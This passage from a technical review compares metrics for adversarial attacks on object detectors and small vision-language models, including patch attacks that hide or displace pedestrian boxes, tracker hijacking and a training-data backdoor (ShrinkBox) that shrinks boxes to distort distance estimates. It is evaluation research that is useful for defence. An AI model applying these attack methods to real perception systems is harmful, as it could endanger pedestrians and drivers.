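AP_loc is 1 in cases B and F and 0 in the other four, while CSR is 1 only in F. A high AP_loc with a low CSR therefore indicates wrong labels, as in case B.

Localisation failures affect CSR because its formula divides by all objects, including those that have lost their boxes. Winter and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a measure of classification that is independent of such failures. If an attack removes four of five correct boxes, CSR falls to 20%, although the one remaining label is right. An attack that keeps all five boxes and mislabels four also gives 20%. Dividing by the number of objects that still have a well-placed box would give 100% in the first example and 20% in the second.

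CSR has been called equivalent to recall with all classes pooled, but the two can differ. If a detector outputs a "truck" box with a score of 0.8 and a "car" box with a score of 0.7 for the same car, recall counts the car as found, but the CSR procedure counts it as a failure because the higher-scoring label is wrong.

### What the two scores show about real attacks

Winter and colleagues tested four attacks on detectors trained on COCO, using the PASCAL VOC 2007 test photographs:

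- CAA causes mislabelling by exploiting which objects usually appear together.
- EBAD also causes mislabelling. It combines several source models and adjusts the perturbation until it fools a chosen victim model.
- OSFD distorts the detector's internal features and aims at no particular failure.
- Phantom Sponges adds false boxes.

The table gives the percentage of the clean score that each detector lost, with AP_loc first and CSR second. CAA used YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as its source models. The EBAD and OSFD figures are for the versions aimed at YOLOv3.

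| Detector | CAA | EBAD | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 52.1 / 67.8 | 19.5 / 51.0 | 93.5 / 70.2 | 10.1 / 11.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.7 / 80.7 | 21.3 / 52.9 | 95.2 / 66.0 | 11.4 / 10.0 |
| DETR | 35.2 / 28.7 | 20.1 / 34.3 | 93.9 / 66.7 | 12.5 / 8.3 |
| YOLOX-l | 7.7 / 7.5 | 8.4 / 10.7 | 89.3 / 63.4 | 13.7 / 11.1 |
| DINO | 2.8 / 2.3 | 3.6 / 2.8 | 29.9 / 12.4 | 1.7 / 0.9 |

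The benchmark also includes FCOS and Mask R-CNN. The paper reports identical AP_loc and CSR results for both, although their mAP scores differ widely, so one of the rows is probably a copying error.

EBAD comes closest to case B. On YOLOv3 it reduced mAP from 75.8% to 19.3% but AP_loc only from 79.6% to 64.1%. AP can't exceed the share of objects found, so at least 64% of the objects still had a well-placed box. Only 42% had one with the right label. If both scores use the same set of boxes, at least 22% of the objects had a well-placed box but the wrong label.

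Raising the perturbation budget from 10 to 50 on the 0–255 scale made almost no difference on YOLOv3, where AP_loc fell from 64.7% to 64.0% and CSR from 42.1% to 41.7%. EBAD may stop once it has fooled the victim model, even if some of the budget remains.

CAA lowers AP_loc more than EBAD does on the two detectors CAA was built on. Winter and colleagues attribute this to CAA sometimes creating spurious detections when it alters an image's context.

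OSFD shows why a fall in AP_loc doesn't always mean that boxes have moved or vanished. When the team computed the attack on Faster R-CNN itself, AP_loc fell to 2.1% but CSR only to 24.3%. Almost a quarter of the objects therefore still had a well-placed box with the right label. If those boxes had ranked first, AP_loc would have been about 24% or higher, so many wrong boxes must have outranked most of them.

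Some of these wrong boxes may lie on empty background, and others may be extra boxes with different labels on real objects. NMS usually keeps the extra boxes, but AP_loc merges the classes, so they become duplicates and count as false positives. Either way, OSFD probably added many boxes, but the benchmark reports no box counts.

Phantom Sponges, the only dedicated fabrication attack in the benchmark, had the smallest effect on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. Winter and colleagues expected this because the attack tries to preserve the original detections. But they also say that AP_loc is particularly sensitive to fabrication, and the attack reduced YOLOv3's AP_loc by only 10.1%. This resembles case F, and neither score measures how many boxes the attack added.

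The benchmark has no vanishing attack because the team found no recent one with public code. They left out the older TOG attacks because these transferred badly. The TOG vanishing attack reduced mAP to 17.22% on the YOLOv3 model it targeted, but only to 66.87% on another YOLOv3 implementation. AP_loc and CSR therefore remain untested on suppression, where CSR is most likely to mislead.

### Transferred attacks and transformers

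The balance between CSR and AP_loc can change when an attack transfers. CAA lowered CSR more than AP_loc on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, as expected of a mislabelling attack, but lowered AP_loc more than CSR on DETR. A mislabelling attack may therefore cause a different mix of failures on a detector it was not built for, as in the earlier example of attacks transferred from SSD300 to SSD512.

Winter and colleagues' evidence that attacks transfer poorly to transformers comes mainly from DINO, a later relative of DETR. OSFD, computed on YOLOv3, removed only 27.3% of DINO's mAP but 89.5% of DETR's, so being a transformer is not enough to protect a detector.

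DINO also has the largest transformer backbone in the test, Swin-L, and none of the attacks used DINO as a source model. Switching OSFD's source model from YOLOv3 to Mask R-CNN, which has a smaller Swin backbone, raised DINO's loss of mAP from 27.3% to 40.2%. Part of DINO's apparent robustness may therefore come from the lack of a similar source model.

Even under that stronger attack, DINO's CSR fell by 18.5%, while its AP_loc fell by 43.4%. The detector still found and correctly labelled about 79% of the objects. The extra false positives probably did more damage than missed or mislabelled objects.

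The separate scores also show where an improvement comes from, which mAP alone cannot. When the team trained YOLOv3 further on ordinary VOC photographs, its mAP under EBAD at a budget of 10 rose from 22.0% to 48.7%. AP_loc rose only from 64.7% to 65.6%, while CSR rose from 42.1% to 60.9%, so almost all of the benefit came from better classification.

### Sorting each error by type

AP_loc and CSR draw on earlier work that diagnoses a detector's errors, including TIDE, a toolbox that Daniel Bolya and colleagues released in 2020. TIDE sorts false positives with two IoU thresholds, normally 0.5 and 0.1:

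- **Classification error:** the box overlaps an object by at least 0.5 but has the wrong class.
- **Localisation error:** the box has the right class, but its overlap is between 0.1 and 0.5.
- **Both:** the overlap is between 0.1 and 0.5, and the class is also wrong.
- **Duplicate:** the box would be correct, but a higher-scoring box already matches the object.
- **Background:** the box overlaps every object by less than 0.1.

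TIDE also counts missed objects, leaving out those that a classification or localisation error already explains.

These counts separate all six cases. Case A has five missed objects, B has five classification errors and C has five localisation errors. D has five background errors and five missed objects, E has ten localisation errors, and F has 20 background errors. This breakdown by error type is close to the four-group one proposed for use with the QCI.

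TIDE mainly estimates the importance of each error type, rather than counting errors, by correcting that type and measuring how much AP rises. This works less well when an attack has removed nearly all correct detections. In case D, deleting the five background boxes leaves AP at zero because the objects are still missing, so the background errors appear harmless. They also appear harmless in case F, because they rank below the correct boxes.

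The raw counts are therefore more useful for studying attacks. Evaluators should take them at the detector's working confidence threshold, because at a threshold of 0.001 a detector can have many background errors even without an attack.

Localisation recall precision (LRP), a 2018 measure, instead combines errors in one score. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the formula is

LRP = [(sum of (1 − IoU) / 0.5 over correct boxes) + false positives + misses] / [correct boxes + false positives + misses].

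A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Correct boxes add more the more loosely they fit. A perfect box adds 0, a box with an IoU of 0.75 adds 0.5, and a false positive or a miss adds 1.

Cases A to E all have an LRP of 1. Case F has an LRP of 20/25 = 0.8, so LRP penalises low-scoring false boxes that AP ignores. LRP also has three separate components: the average position error of the correct boxes, the share of returned boxes that are false, and the share of objects missed. These components identify case A, which has no boxes, but they don't distinguish B to E from one another, because in all four every box is false and every object is missed.

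A common version, optimal LRP, uses the confidence threshold that gives each class the lowest error. In case F, that threshold would be just above the scores of the false boxes, and the error would be 0. A real system can't choose a new threshold after each attack, so evaluators should set the threshold on clean images and keep it for attacked ones.

A simpler way to look for displacement is to compare AP at IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75. If an attack lowers every box's IoU to 0.6, AP is still 1.00 at 0.5 but drops to 0 at 0.75. A widening gap between the two scores therefore suggests that boxes fit their objects less closely but still meet the 0.5 threshold.

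The gap does not help once AP at 0.5 has reached zero, and it adds little for EMS-YOLO, whose QCI barely changed under the stricter mAP.

### Success rates for particular failures

A success rate can measure one type of failure directly. Besides the vanishing and fabrication rates described earlier, which measure lost overlap and a higher count, Chow and colleagues define a rate for mislabelling as the share of clean detections that still have a well-placed box but now carry the attacker's chosen label. A related misdetection rate counts any wrong label. All of these rates compare the detector's output on the attacked image with its output on the clean image, so they need no human annotations, but any error on the clean image becomes part of the baseline.

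Chow and colleagues apply each success rate only to the attack it was designed for, but applying all three to every attack would distinguish more of the cases. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, case E would count as a success for both vanishing and fabrication, F only for fabrication, and B only for mislabelling, assuming its wrong labels were the intended ones. Cases A, C and D would still look the same, with 100% for vanishing and 0% for the other two.

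ShiftAttack's success rate would help identify case C. As Winter and colleagues describe it, an object counts as a success only if it has no correct box but has a false positive with the right label and a valid overlap, so a vanished object does not count. With a minimum overlap of 0.3, case C would score 100% and cases A and D would score 0%.

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same type of failure. Winter and colleagues note that EBAD requires an IoU above 0.3 for a successful mislabelling, whereas Chow and colleagues let the evaluator choose the threshold. A lower threshold accepts boxes that have partly moved off the object, so a mislabelling success rate can include detections that are also misplaced.

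Another option is to report the miss rate, the share of objects without a correct box, together with the number of false positives per image. Case A has a miss rate of 100% and no false positives, and case F has a miss rate of 0% and 20 false positives. These two measures don't separate cases B, C and D, which all have a 100% miss rate and five false positives.

### Counting boxes and measuring their overlap

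Count-based measures of attack strength existed well before the DRR. *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) uses two from earlier work. The image-level blind degree is the share of images in which the detector still finds at least one object above a confidence threshold. The instance-level blind degree is the average number of such detections per image.

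Despite their name, both measures fall as the detector becomes blinder. The image-level version separates only case A from the others, because an image counts if even one box remains. The instance-level version is the detection count per image.

The box ratio that Jacob and colleagues use contains the same information as the DRR. A ratio of 0.71 means a DRR of 29%. But they also report the accumulated IoU, which shows whether the remaining boxes are near the original ones. For each frame, they add up the IoU of every clean box with every attacked box:

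accumulated IoU = sum of IoU(clean box i, attacked box j) over all pairs,

and then average the totals over the video. Applied to the six cases, with objects far enough apart that their boxes don't overlap, the two measures give:

| Case | Box ratio | Accumulated IoU |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 5.0 |
| A: all vanish | 0 | 0 |
| B: wrong labels | 1 | 5.0 |
| C: moved to an IoU of 0.33 | 1 | 1.7 |
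| D: replaced by background boxes | 1 | 0 |
| E: two fragments each | 2 | 4.0 |
| F: 20 false boxes added | 5 | 5.0 |

Each case has a different pair of values. Only case B looks like an unattacked image, because neither measure uses labels. The accumulated IoU also separates case C from case D, which the detection count and mAP@50 cannot do even together.

Jacob and colleagues designed the measure for vanishing attacks, and it has drawbacks in other uses. The ten fragments in case E total 4.0, the same as five boxes with an IoU of 0.8 each. The total also depends on how crowded the scene is. If two people stand so close that their boxes have an IoU of 0.3, the clean frame totals 2.6 instead of 2, because the sum adds that overlap once for each box. Matching each clean box to at most one attacked box would avoid both problems.

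*VerifIoU* (2024) measures position alone and looks for the worst case instead of an average. Its example is an aircraft camera image that contains one runway. A detector is stable if, for every allowed perturbation, its highest-scoring box keeps an IoU of at least t with the runway:

minimum IoU over all allowed perturbations ≥ t.

The stability property is a stricter test than running one attack, since it covers every perturbation in the permitted set. But it considers only the order of the confidence scores, not their size. Suppose an attack lowers the best box's score from 0.9 to 0.05, and that score is still the highest. The box passes the test, although a confidence threshold of 0.25 would remove it. The stability property therefore needs to be used with a separate check for suppression.

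### Why the surviving boxes can look better

The average fit of the boxes that remain after an attack can be misleading, as in the LiDAR tests, because the attack also determines which boxes remain.

The average IoU of the detected boxes can rise under attack even when localisation has not improved. For example, a detector might find ten objects, five with boxes at an IoU of 0.6 and five at 0.9, for an average of 0.75. If an attack removes the five looser boxes and leaves the others unchanged, the average rises to 0.9.

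The bias can also hide displacement. Suppose the attack removes the same five boxes and shifts the remaining five, lowering their overlap from 0.9 to 0.8. The average overlap still rises from 0.75 to 0.80, although every surviving box fits worse.

Comparing each object's IoU before and after the attack solves this part of the problem. The five objects that have a box both times have an average IoU of 0.9 before and 0.8 after, a loss of 0.1. In the first example, the paired change is correctly zero because no boxes moved.

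One could instead give every missing box an IoU of 0. The average in the first example would then fall from 0.75 to 0.45, which reflects the damage but doesn't show whether the attack removed boxes or made them less accurate. An attack that kept all ten boxes but reduced each one's IoU to 0.45 would produce the same average. Reporting the number of lost boxes and the paired change in IoU separately is clearer.

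*LexiDet-OVD* (2026) addresses a similar problem in detectors that take a text prompt, testing how they respond to different wordings rather than to adversarial attacks. It calculates the change in box position only for objects that the detector finds with both prompts, and reports how many objects and classes each average covers. A separate score, the detection Jaccard, tracks whether the object is found at all and excludes prompt pairs in which both prompts miss it.

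An attack study could compare the clean and attacked images instead of the two prompts. In the example above, the detector finds all ten objects before the attack and five afterwards, so the Jaccard score is 5/10 = 0.5. The evaluator would also report a paired IoU change of −0.1, based on the five objects detected in both images.

Pairing still leaves a smaller bias, because the matching cut-off can exclude the boxes that an attack displaces most. Suppose five boxes start at an IoU of 0.9, and an attack moves two to 0.8 and three to 0.4. A cut-off of 0.5 keeps only the first two, whose average IoU is 0.8. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 includes all five, and the average is 0.56. The position component of LRP has this bias because it covers only correct boxes. A low cut-off is better for studying displacement, although in a crowded scene it may match a box to the wrong object.

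Label accuracy has the same selection problem. If an attack removes detections of the objects that the detector found hardest to classify, the remaining labels will look more accurate. CSR avoids this by keeping every object in the denominator, but it counts a missing box as a wrong label. Evaluators could again compare paired images and report how many objects with a well-placed box in both changed class.

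### Could earlier measures have shown the gap?

Anyone who reports both detection count and accuracy for the same attack can see whether the two move together or apart. Several researchers had already reported both when Kang and Baek wrote that no existing metric measures this, so their claim is hard to defend if taken literally.

The best example is again the TOG mislabelling attack from 2020, which left the detection count almost unchanged on three ordinary detectors. For the version that targets the least likely class, Chow and colleagues' figures imply mAP losses of 96.6% for YOLOv3, 98.5% for SSD512 and 97.9% for Faster R-CNN. If the count stayed the same, the QCI would be about +97 to +98 for all three, well above the +63.0 for EMS-YOLO.

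Accuracy may fall less in other set-ups. When Winter and colleagues ran the two mislabelling versions on TOG's own YOLOv3 model, mAP fell from 78.72% to 20.53% and 16.44%, whereas the original study reported an mAP of about 3% for both. Winter and colleagues don't explain the difference. Even these smaller losses would give a QCI of about +74 to +79 if the number of detections stayed the same.

Other attack papers also paired a count with an accuracy measure. Winter and colleagues report in their survey that U-DOS, a vanishing attack, was evaluated with mAP and blind degree. A patch attack that creates false positives was evaluated with mAP and the average number of instances created, and Phantom Sponges with recall and the number of objects created. The box ratio and accumulated IoU appeared together in October 2025, six months before the QCI.

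Kang and Baek discuss the TOG attacks and distinguish quality corruption from them because their own attack has no objective that preserves the count. That is a fair distinction between the attacks, but it doesn't affect whether earlier measures could reveal the gap.

Kang and Baek's narrower claim to have made the first explicit measurement on an ordinary detector is also doubtful. The TOG study had already reported a sharp fall in both detection count and mAP under its vanishing attack on YOLOv3. The attack Kang and Baek use also lowers confidence, so the two tests are quite similar.

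Kang and Baek add exact percentages for both losses at a stated confidence threshold and combine them in one index, whereas Chow and colleagues show the counts only as curves. Kang and Baek also found that the two losses diverged under an attack that was not designed to separate them. Earlier measures could have shown this divergence, but nobody seems to have applied them to a spiking detector.

### Which cases each measure can tell apart

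In the table below, a slash separates cases that a measure distinguishes, and cases written together get the same result. The last column lists any case that gets the same result as an image with no attack. The comparison assumes that evaluators know the clean result and use a fixed confidence threshold.

| Measure | Cases it can tell apart | Looks like no attack |
|---|---|---|
| mAP@50 | ABCDE / F | F |
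| Detection count or box ratio | A / BCD / E / F | B, C, D |
| QCI | A / BCD / E / F | A |
| AP_loc and CSR | ACDE / B / F | F |
| AP_loc, CSR and detection count | A / B / CD / E / F | None |
| Miss rate and false positives per image | A / BCD / E / F | None |
| The three LRP components | A / BCDE / F | None |
| Vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling success rates | ACD / B / E / F | None |
| Box ratio and accumulated IoU | A / B / C / D / E / F | B |
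| TIDE error counts | A / B / C / D / E / F | None |

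## When a patch moves or splits the box instead of removing it

Most patches worn by people are meant to remove the person's box. Often some box survives, but it may cover only the upper body, break into pieces or land elsewhere in the image. Two studies disagree about how much this matters. Cao and colleagues (August 2025) count a badly fitting box as a failed attack because they expect a car to stop for it anyway. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, consider a wrong box more dangerous than no box.

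### Split and shrunken boxes

Cao and colleagues show photographs of people with a patch from T-SEA, a 2023 method that trains a patch on one detector and relies on transfer to fool others. The mAP on these photographs is close to zero, yet the detector still draws at least one box on every person.

In some of the photographs, as in case E, several boxes each cover part of the same person, but none reaches an IoU of 0.5. In others, a single box covers too little of the person. A box around the top 45% of someone's body has an IoU of 0.45, so it doesn't count as a correct detection under mAP@50.

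Cao and colleagues' own patch, P³A, also splits boxes. In some of its failures, the detector returned one box on the head and another over the patch and lower body. The team suggests the patch may have come to resemble a head during training, but doesn't test this.

They propose the practical attack success rate (PASR) to exclude such cases. A person counts as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps their ground-truth box at all, and an image counts as a success if at least one person in it is hidden:

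PASR = images with at least one hidden person / all images tested.

The test uses the detector's own output on the clean image as ground truth and leaves out images in which the detector found nobody. The more common attack success rate (ASR) is the share of people left without a correct box at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5.

The table shows the effect of two patches on YOLOv3, averaged over eight datasets. One is T-SEA's patch, trained on YOLOv2, and the other is random noise.

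| Patch | mAP | ASR | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 87.61% | 12.09% | 16.99% |
| T-SEA | 32.22% | 52.28% | 36.16% |

The T-SEA patch cuts YOLOv3's mAP by about two-thirds, and just over half of the people lose their correct box, but only 36% of the images contain a hidden person. Cao and colleagues see gaps like this as evidence that mAP and ASR overstate how well patches work.

However, PASR counts images and ASR counts people, so the two values aren't directly comparable. PASR has the stricter rule for each person, yet it is higher than ASR for random noise. This can happen because one hidden person is enough for the whole image to count as a success. If a patch hides one person in a group of ten and the other nine keep correct boxes, ASR is 10% and PASR is 100%. We therefore can't subtract 36.16 from 52.28 and conclude that 16% of people kept a badly fitting box. To find that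 percentage, evaluators could use the same boxes to calculate the share of people who are completely hidden.

Comparing two patches on the same images avoids the problem. On COCO photographs, with both patches trained on YOLOv3, P³A reduced mAP to 24.27% and T-SEA only to 47.77%, but P³A hid someone in fewer of the images (31.62%, compared with 38.88% for T-SEA). This is good evidence for Cao and colleagues' criticism, even though their own attack did worse in this comparison.

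Researchers still rely on mAP to judge whether an attack succeeded. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), for example, uses it as the main measure and reports that one patch lowered YOLOv9's mAP to 6.95% on INRIA, a set of photographs of people. Boxes disappear in the paper's sample images, but mAP doesn't measure how often this happened.

PASR can also understate an attack's effect, because any overlap with a box counts as a detection. In a crowd, a box around one person may slightly overlap another whom the detector missed. An attack that covered the image in false boxes would have a PASR close to zero, since every person would overlap at least one box.

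### Three ways to miss a person

Liang and colleagues tested eleven models on images that each contain one person. Three were detectors with a fixed list of classes, and three were open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever a text prompt names. The other five were vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and a prompt and answer in text, including the coordinates of a box if the prompt asks for one. All five are small enough to be candidates for running on board a robot or car.

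The team trained a separate patch for each model, with full access to it. The patch lowers whatever the model uses to report a person:

- for a fixed-class detector, the highest "person" confidence;
- for an open-vocabulary detector, the closest match between any image region and the word "person";
- for a VLM, the probability of the token that starts the person's box (a token is a unit of text, which the model outputs one at a time).

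Each of these objectives is a form of suppression, and none rewards a box in the wrong place.

The patch is a square at the centre of the person, half as wide as the shorter side of the person's box. Training used 1,324 images. The team tested the patches on 331 similar validation images and on 999 street scenes from Waymo, a self-driving dataset not used in training. They added every patch digitally and never printed one, so "physical" in the paper's title refers only to the kind of attack.

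Any object stuck on a person hides part of them, which could explain some of the missed detections. To control for this, the team first covers the same area with a plain grey square and keeps only the images in which the model still finds the person. The conditional attack success rate (cASR) is the share of those images in which the adversarial patch makes the model fail:

cASR = images found with the grey patch but missed with the adversarial patch / images found with the grey patch.

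Suppose a model finds the person in 90 of 100 images with the grey patch, and the adversarial patch breaks 45 of those 90. The cASR is 45/90, or 50%. If the other ten images also fail with the adversarial patch, the ordinary success rate would be 55%, which is too high because it includes ten failures that the grey patch also causes. Subtracting those ten would give 45%, which is too low because the total still includes ten images that the adversarial patch could not break.

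Liang and colleagues divide the failures into three groups. Omission, their term for suppression, means that the model returns no valid box. Substitution means that a box lands on the patch, with an IoU of at least 0.5. In displacement, the model returns a box whose IoU is below 0.5 with both the person and the patch. The table gives these three shares and the cASR they add up to, in per cent of the images found with the grey patch. The first number in each cell is for the validation images and the second is for Waymo:

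| Model | Omission | Substitution | Displacement | cASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 72.8 / 81.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 5.5 / 4.6 | 78.3 / 86.1 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 53.5 / 61.2 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 8.4 / 18.7 | 61.9 / 80.4 |
| GDINO-Tiny | 49.4 / 8.8 | 3.4 / 16.6 | 10.8 / 36.7 | 63.6 / 62.1 |
| InternVL3-2B | 56.7 / 4.6 | 0.0 / 1.3 | 1.0 / 29.5 | 57.7 / 35.4 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 53.4 / 8.9 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 1.9 / 6.3 | 55.2 / 15.4 |
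| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.5 / 0.9 | 18.7 / 38.8 | 20.1 / 39.7 |

YOLO11s and RT-DETRv2 are fixed-class detectors, GDINO-Tiny (a small version of Grounding DINO) is an open-vocabulary detector, and the last three are VLMs. The patch makes YOLO11s fail on 78.3% of validation images, and the box disappears in 72.8% of all validation images. Qwen3-VL-2B fails less often, and never by omission. GDINO-Tiny has almost the same cASR on both sets of images, but its omissions fall from 49.4% on one to 8.8% on the other, while displacement rises from 10.8% to 36.7%.

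### A model that always writes a box

Liang and colleagues attribute most of these differences to the form of the model's output. An ordinary detector drops any box whose score falls below the threshold. InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B can lose boxes in a similar way, because they begin a box with a special token. If the patch makes that token unlikely enough, no box follows. On the validation images, more than 96% of both models' failures are omissions.

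Qwen3-VL-2B and two other VLMs, MiniCPM-V 4.6 and LFM2.5-VL-3B, write coordinates as ordinary text and have no such token. When asked where the person is, they nearly always give coordinates, so the patch usually succeeds only if it makes those coordinates wrong enough. Removing a box guarantees a failure, but a slightly shifted box may still count as correct. This would also explain why these three have the lowest cASR of the five VLMs on the validation images, between 9.2% and 20.1%.

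Tests without an attack support this explanation. *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (2026) reports that models of this kind still produce boxes when asked to find an object that isn't in the image. In *VLM-guided Grounding Expert for Generalised Referring Expression Comprehension* (2026), two versions of Qwen3.5, a later model family than the one Liang and colleagues attacked, did much worse when the object was absent than when there was one object to find. The larger version was better at returning no box, so this tendency may weaken as models improve.

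The prompt can also affect how often a model omits the box. MiniCPM-V 4.6 omitted it in 0.7% of images with its original prompt, which included the instruction to output "ONLY the bounding box". With the same patch and three other wordings, it omitted the box in 7% to 9% of images. Qwen3-VL-2B never omitted the box with any of its four prompts.

Output format is also confounded with the attack's objective. The patch for InternVL3-2B targets the token the model needs to start a box, so the missing boxes are unsurprising. A patch trained to make Qwen3-VL-2B write that nobody is present might well cause omissions too. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't aim for an empty answer and that other objectives need testing.

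The format does not explain the Waymo results either. InternVL3-2B uses the same special token there, but only 13% of its failures are omissions, probably because a patch trained on everyday photographs no longer suppresses the token reliably in street scenes, although it still disturbs the coordinates. Failure by omission does largely disappear on Waymo for InternVL3-2B, as Liang and colleagues say of both token-based models. PaliGemma 2-3B has far fewer failures of any kind on Waymo, but 58% of them are still omissions.

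### Were the displaced boxes already there?

Liang and colleagues can record a box as displaced when no box has moved, because they accept any "person" box from the detector as a possible match. Suppose GDINO-Tiny returns two boxes on a street scene with the grey patch, a correct one on the pedestrian and a false one on a signpost. The adversarial patch then pushes the correct box's score below the threshold. The signpost box remains, so the image counts as displacement, although the number of boxes fell from two to one. The paper reports no check for whether the remaining box was already present with the grey patch.

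GDINO-Tiny's scores make this explanation plausible. Its cASR on the validation images is 63.6% at the standard threshold of 0.3 but only 4.5% at 0.1, so most of the people it missed still had a well-placed box with a score between 0.1 and 0.3. The patch had mainly lowered the score of the right box, and in a busy street other boxes could easily stay above the threshold. With YOLO11s, however, reducing the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 only lowers cASR from 78.3% to 67.2%, so most of the missing boxes don't reappear.

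Leftover boxes are a less likely explanation for Qwen3-VL-2B. Its original prompt requested every person in the image, which could produce several boxes. But displacement only fell from 18.7% to between 13.6% and 16.3% when the prompt requested just one person. If the model returns one box, and that box was correctly placed with the grey patch, the adversarial patch must have moved it.

However, a box counts as displaced even if its IoU falls only from 0.52 to 0.48, which on a distant pedestrian takes a change of only a pixel or so. When the team raised the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.9, Qwen3-VL-2B's cASR rose from 20.1% to 95.6%, still without any omissions. At 0.9, a box 100 pixels wide fails if it shifts sideways by 6 pixels, so many of the boxes counted as displaced may be almost right.

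InternVL3-2B's Waymo results are shaky for another reason. The model found the person in about 276 of the 999 clean images (27.6%), but in 305 when a grey square covered part of the person. At least 29 people were therefore easier to find with the square, perhaps because it drew attention to the right area. If a plain square can change the boxes this much, some of the displacement may be a reaction to any new pattern, not to this particular patch.

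A patch of random noise would show how many boxes fall below an IoU of 0.5 for that reason. To identify leftovers, the team could check whether each displaced box matches one the model already returned with the grey patch.

### Do ordinary networks only suppress?

These results are relevant to Kang and Baek's claim that simple attacks on ordinary detectors suppress boxes, and that a less visible failure requires an attack designed to cause it. None of the eleven models is a spiking network, and every patch was trained only to suppress boxes.

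The claim holds up well for the three fixed-class detectors, where omissions make up 86% to 95% of failures on the validation images and at least three-quarters on Waymo. It doesn't hold for Qwen3-VL-2B, which never omitted a box. Qwen3-VL-2B is a VLM and not a detector in the usual sense, but it does the same job here, and its output format alone is enough to keep the number of boxes from falling.

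GDINO-Tiny would be a stronger counterexample because it is a detector with a confidence threshold. If it had returned exactly one box per image with the grey patch and at most one with the adversarial patch, its omissions would equal the detection rate reduction and its cASR would equal the loss of accuracy. The difference between them is 53.3 points on Waymo, close to EMS-YOLO's QCI of +63.0. For YOLO11s on the validation images, the difference is 5.5 points.

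But leftover boxes would inflate this figure. In the signpost example, the count halves, yet the image is still recorded as a displacement. Until someone publishes the counts for GDINO-Tiny, we can't tell whether it kept most of its boxes or just one false box in many images. Qwen3-VL-2B is the clearer exception, but the effect is mild. About 80% of the people it found with the grey patch still had a correct box, whereas EMS-YOLO lost 92% of its accuracy.

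The attacks also differ in that Kang and Baek perturb each whole image separately, whereas each of these patches has to work on every image. A patch may leave a model's response to the rest of the scene intact, making false boxes elsewhere more likely to remain.

### Is a wrong box worse than none?

Cao and colleagues argue that a car will still slow down or stop when the box covers only a pedestrian's upper body, because it still detects a person, though a smaller one. They cite FMVSS 127, a US rule on automatic emergency braking, which they say requires a 100% pass rate in its mandated test. The rule is a good reason to treat even one undetected pedestrian as a hazard, but it doesn't show that a badly fitting box is safe.

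Liang and colleagues argue that an empty output reveals a failure, whereas a misplaced box looks like a correct one and can mislead whatever system uses it. This is persuasive when there is already reason to expect a person, such as a box in the previous frame or an instruction telling a robot whom to follow. On the road, however, an empty output is also correct whenever nobody is there. Every image in their test contains a person, so the test can't show how often a system would recognise an empty output as an error.

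Neither team tested how a car responds to a wrong box, but Cao and colleagues filmed a person wearing a printed P³A patch from a car approaching at about 7 km/h. During the last 4 metres, YOLOv4-tiny failed to detect the person for 69 consecutive frames, or 2.3 seconds. With the T-SEA patch, it missed the person for only 9 frames. The experiment shows that a printed patch can hide a person from a detector at close range, but it did not measure braking.

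Even when an attack makes an object disappear completely, the car may not crash, so a detector's failure rate is a poor guide to how often the car would fail. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested earlier object-hiding attacks in a closed-loop setup, where the car's decisions affect what it sees next. None of them caused a collision or a traffic violation until they were redesigned around the whole driving system.

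Part of the disagreement comes from the boxes each team has in mind. Those in Cao and colleagues' examples still overlap the person. Liang and colleagues describe a displaced box as landing on neither the person nor the patch, but their definition only requires an IoU below 0.5 with each. A box that covers 45% of a person can count as displaced. Treating the objects in the earlier cases as people, each in a separate image, gives these results:

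| Case | What happens to the box | Liang and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It vanishes | Omission | Person hidden |
| C | It moves sideways to an IoU of 0.33 | Displacement | Attack failed |
| D | A box on background replaces it | Displacement | Person hidden |
| E | It splits into two fragments | Displacement | Attack failed |

In case C, Cao and colleagues are probably right. The box still covers half of the person and has the correct height. If the person is half a metre wide, the box is off by only 25 centimetres, and a car heading towards the person should still react.

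In case C, the shifted box could mislead a tracker, which links boxes across frames to estimate how objects are moving. At 30 frames per second, a jump of 25 centimetres between two frames looks like a speed of 7.5 metres per second, although trackers usually smooth out such jumps. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) describes a patch designed to exploit this. The patch erases the box of the car in front and creates a similar one slightly to the side, so the tracker estimates a false velocity. One frame can be enough to send the track well off course, either out of the lane or into it. A shifted box can do harm that a missing box would not, because a tracker can often keep following an object through a brief gap in detections.

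Both teams regard case D as dangerous. The person has no box, as in case A, and PASR does not distinguish between the two cases. Liang and colleagues would call D worse because the output looks normal, and a monitor that only counts boxes would miss it. The car may brake for a false box on the road ahead and still avoid the person, but it may drive on if the false box is on the pavement.

Case E is harder for Cao and colleagues to dismiss. Some systems estimate distance from the height of a box, because a person twice as far away looks half as tall. If the box splits into an upper and a lower fragment, each 40% of the full height, both make the person seem 2.5 times as far away as they are. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to brake to a stop. If it began braking only when the estimated distance was 14 metres, the person would actually be 5.6 metres away. The lower fragment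 would give a better estimate in a system that calculates distance from where the box meets the ground, and radar or LiDAR could also correct the error.

*ShrinkBox* (2025) exploits this weakness, though with a backdoor planted through the training data instead of a patch. The compromised detector returns boxes that are too small, so a second network that relies on their height and width places the objects too far away. The attack is designed to produce a distance error of about 5 metres. A car that detects what Cao and colleagues call a "smaller pedestrian" may therefore stop too late.

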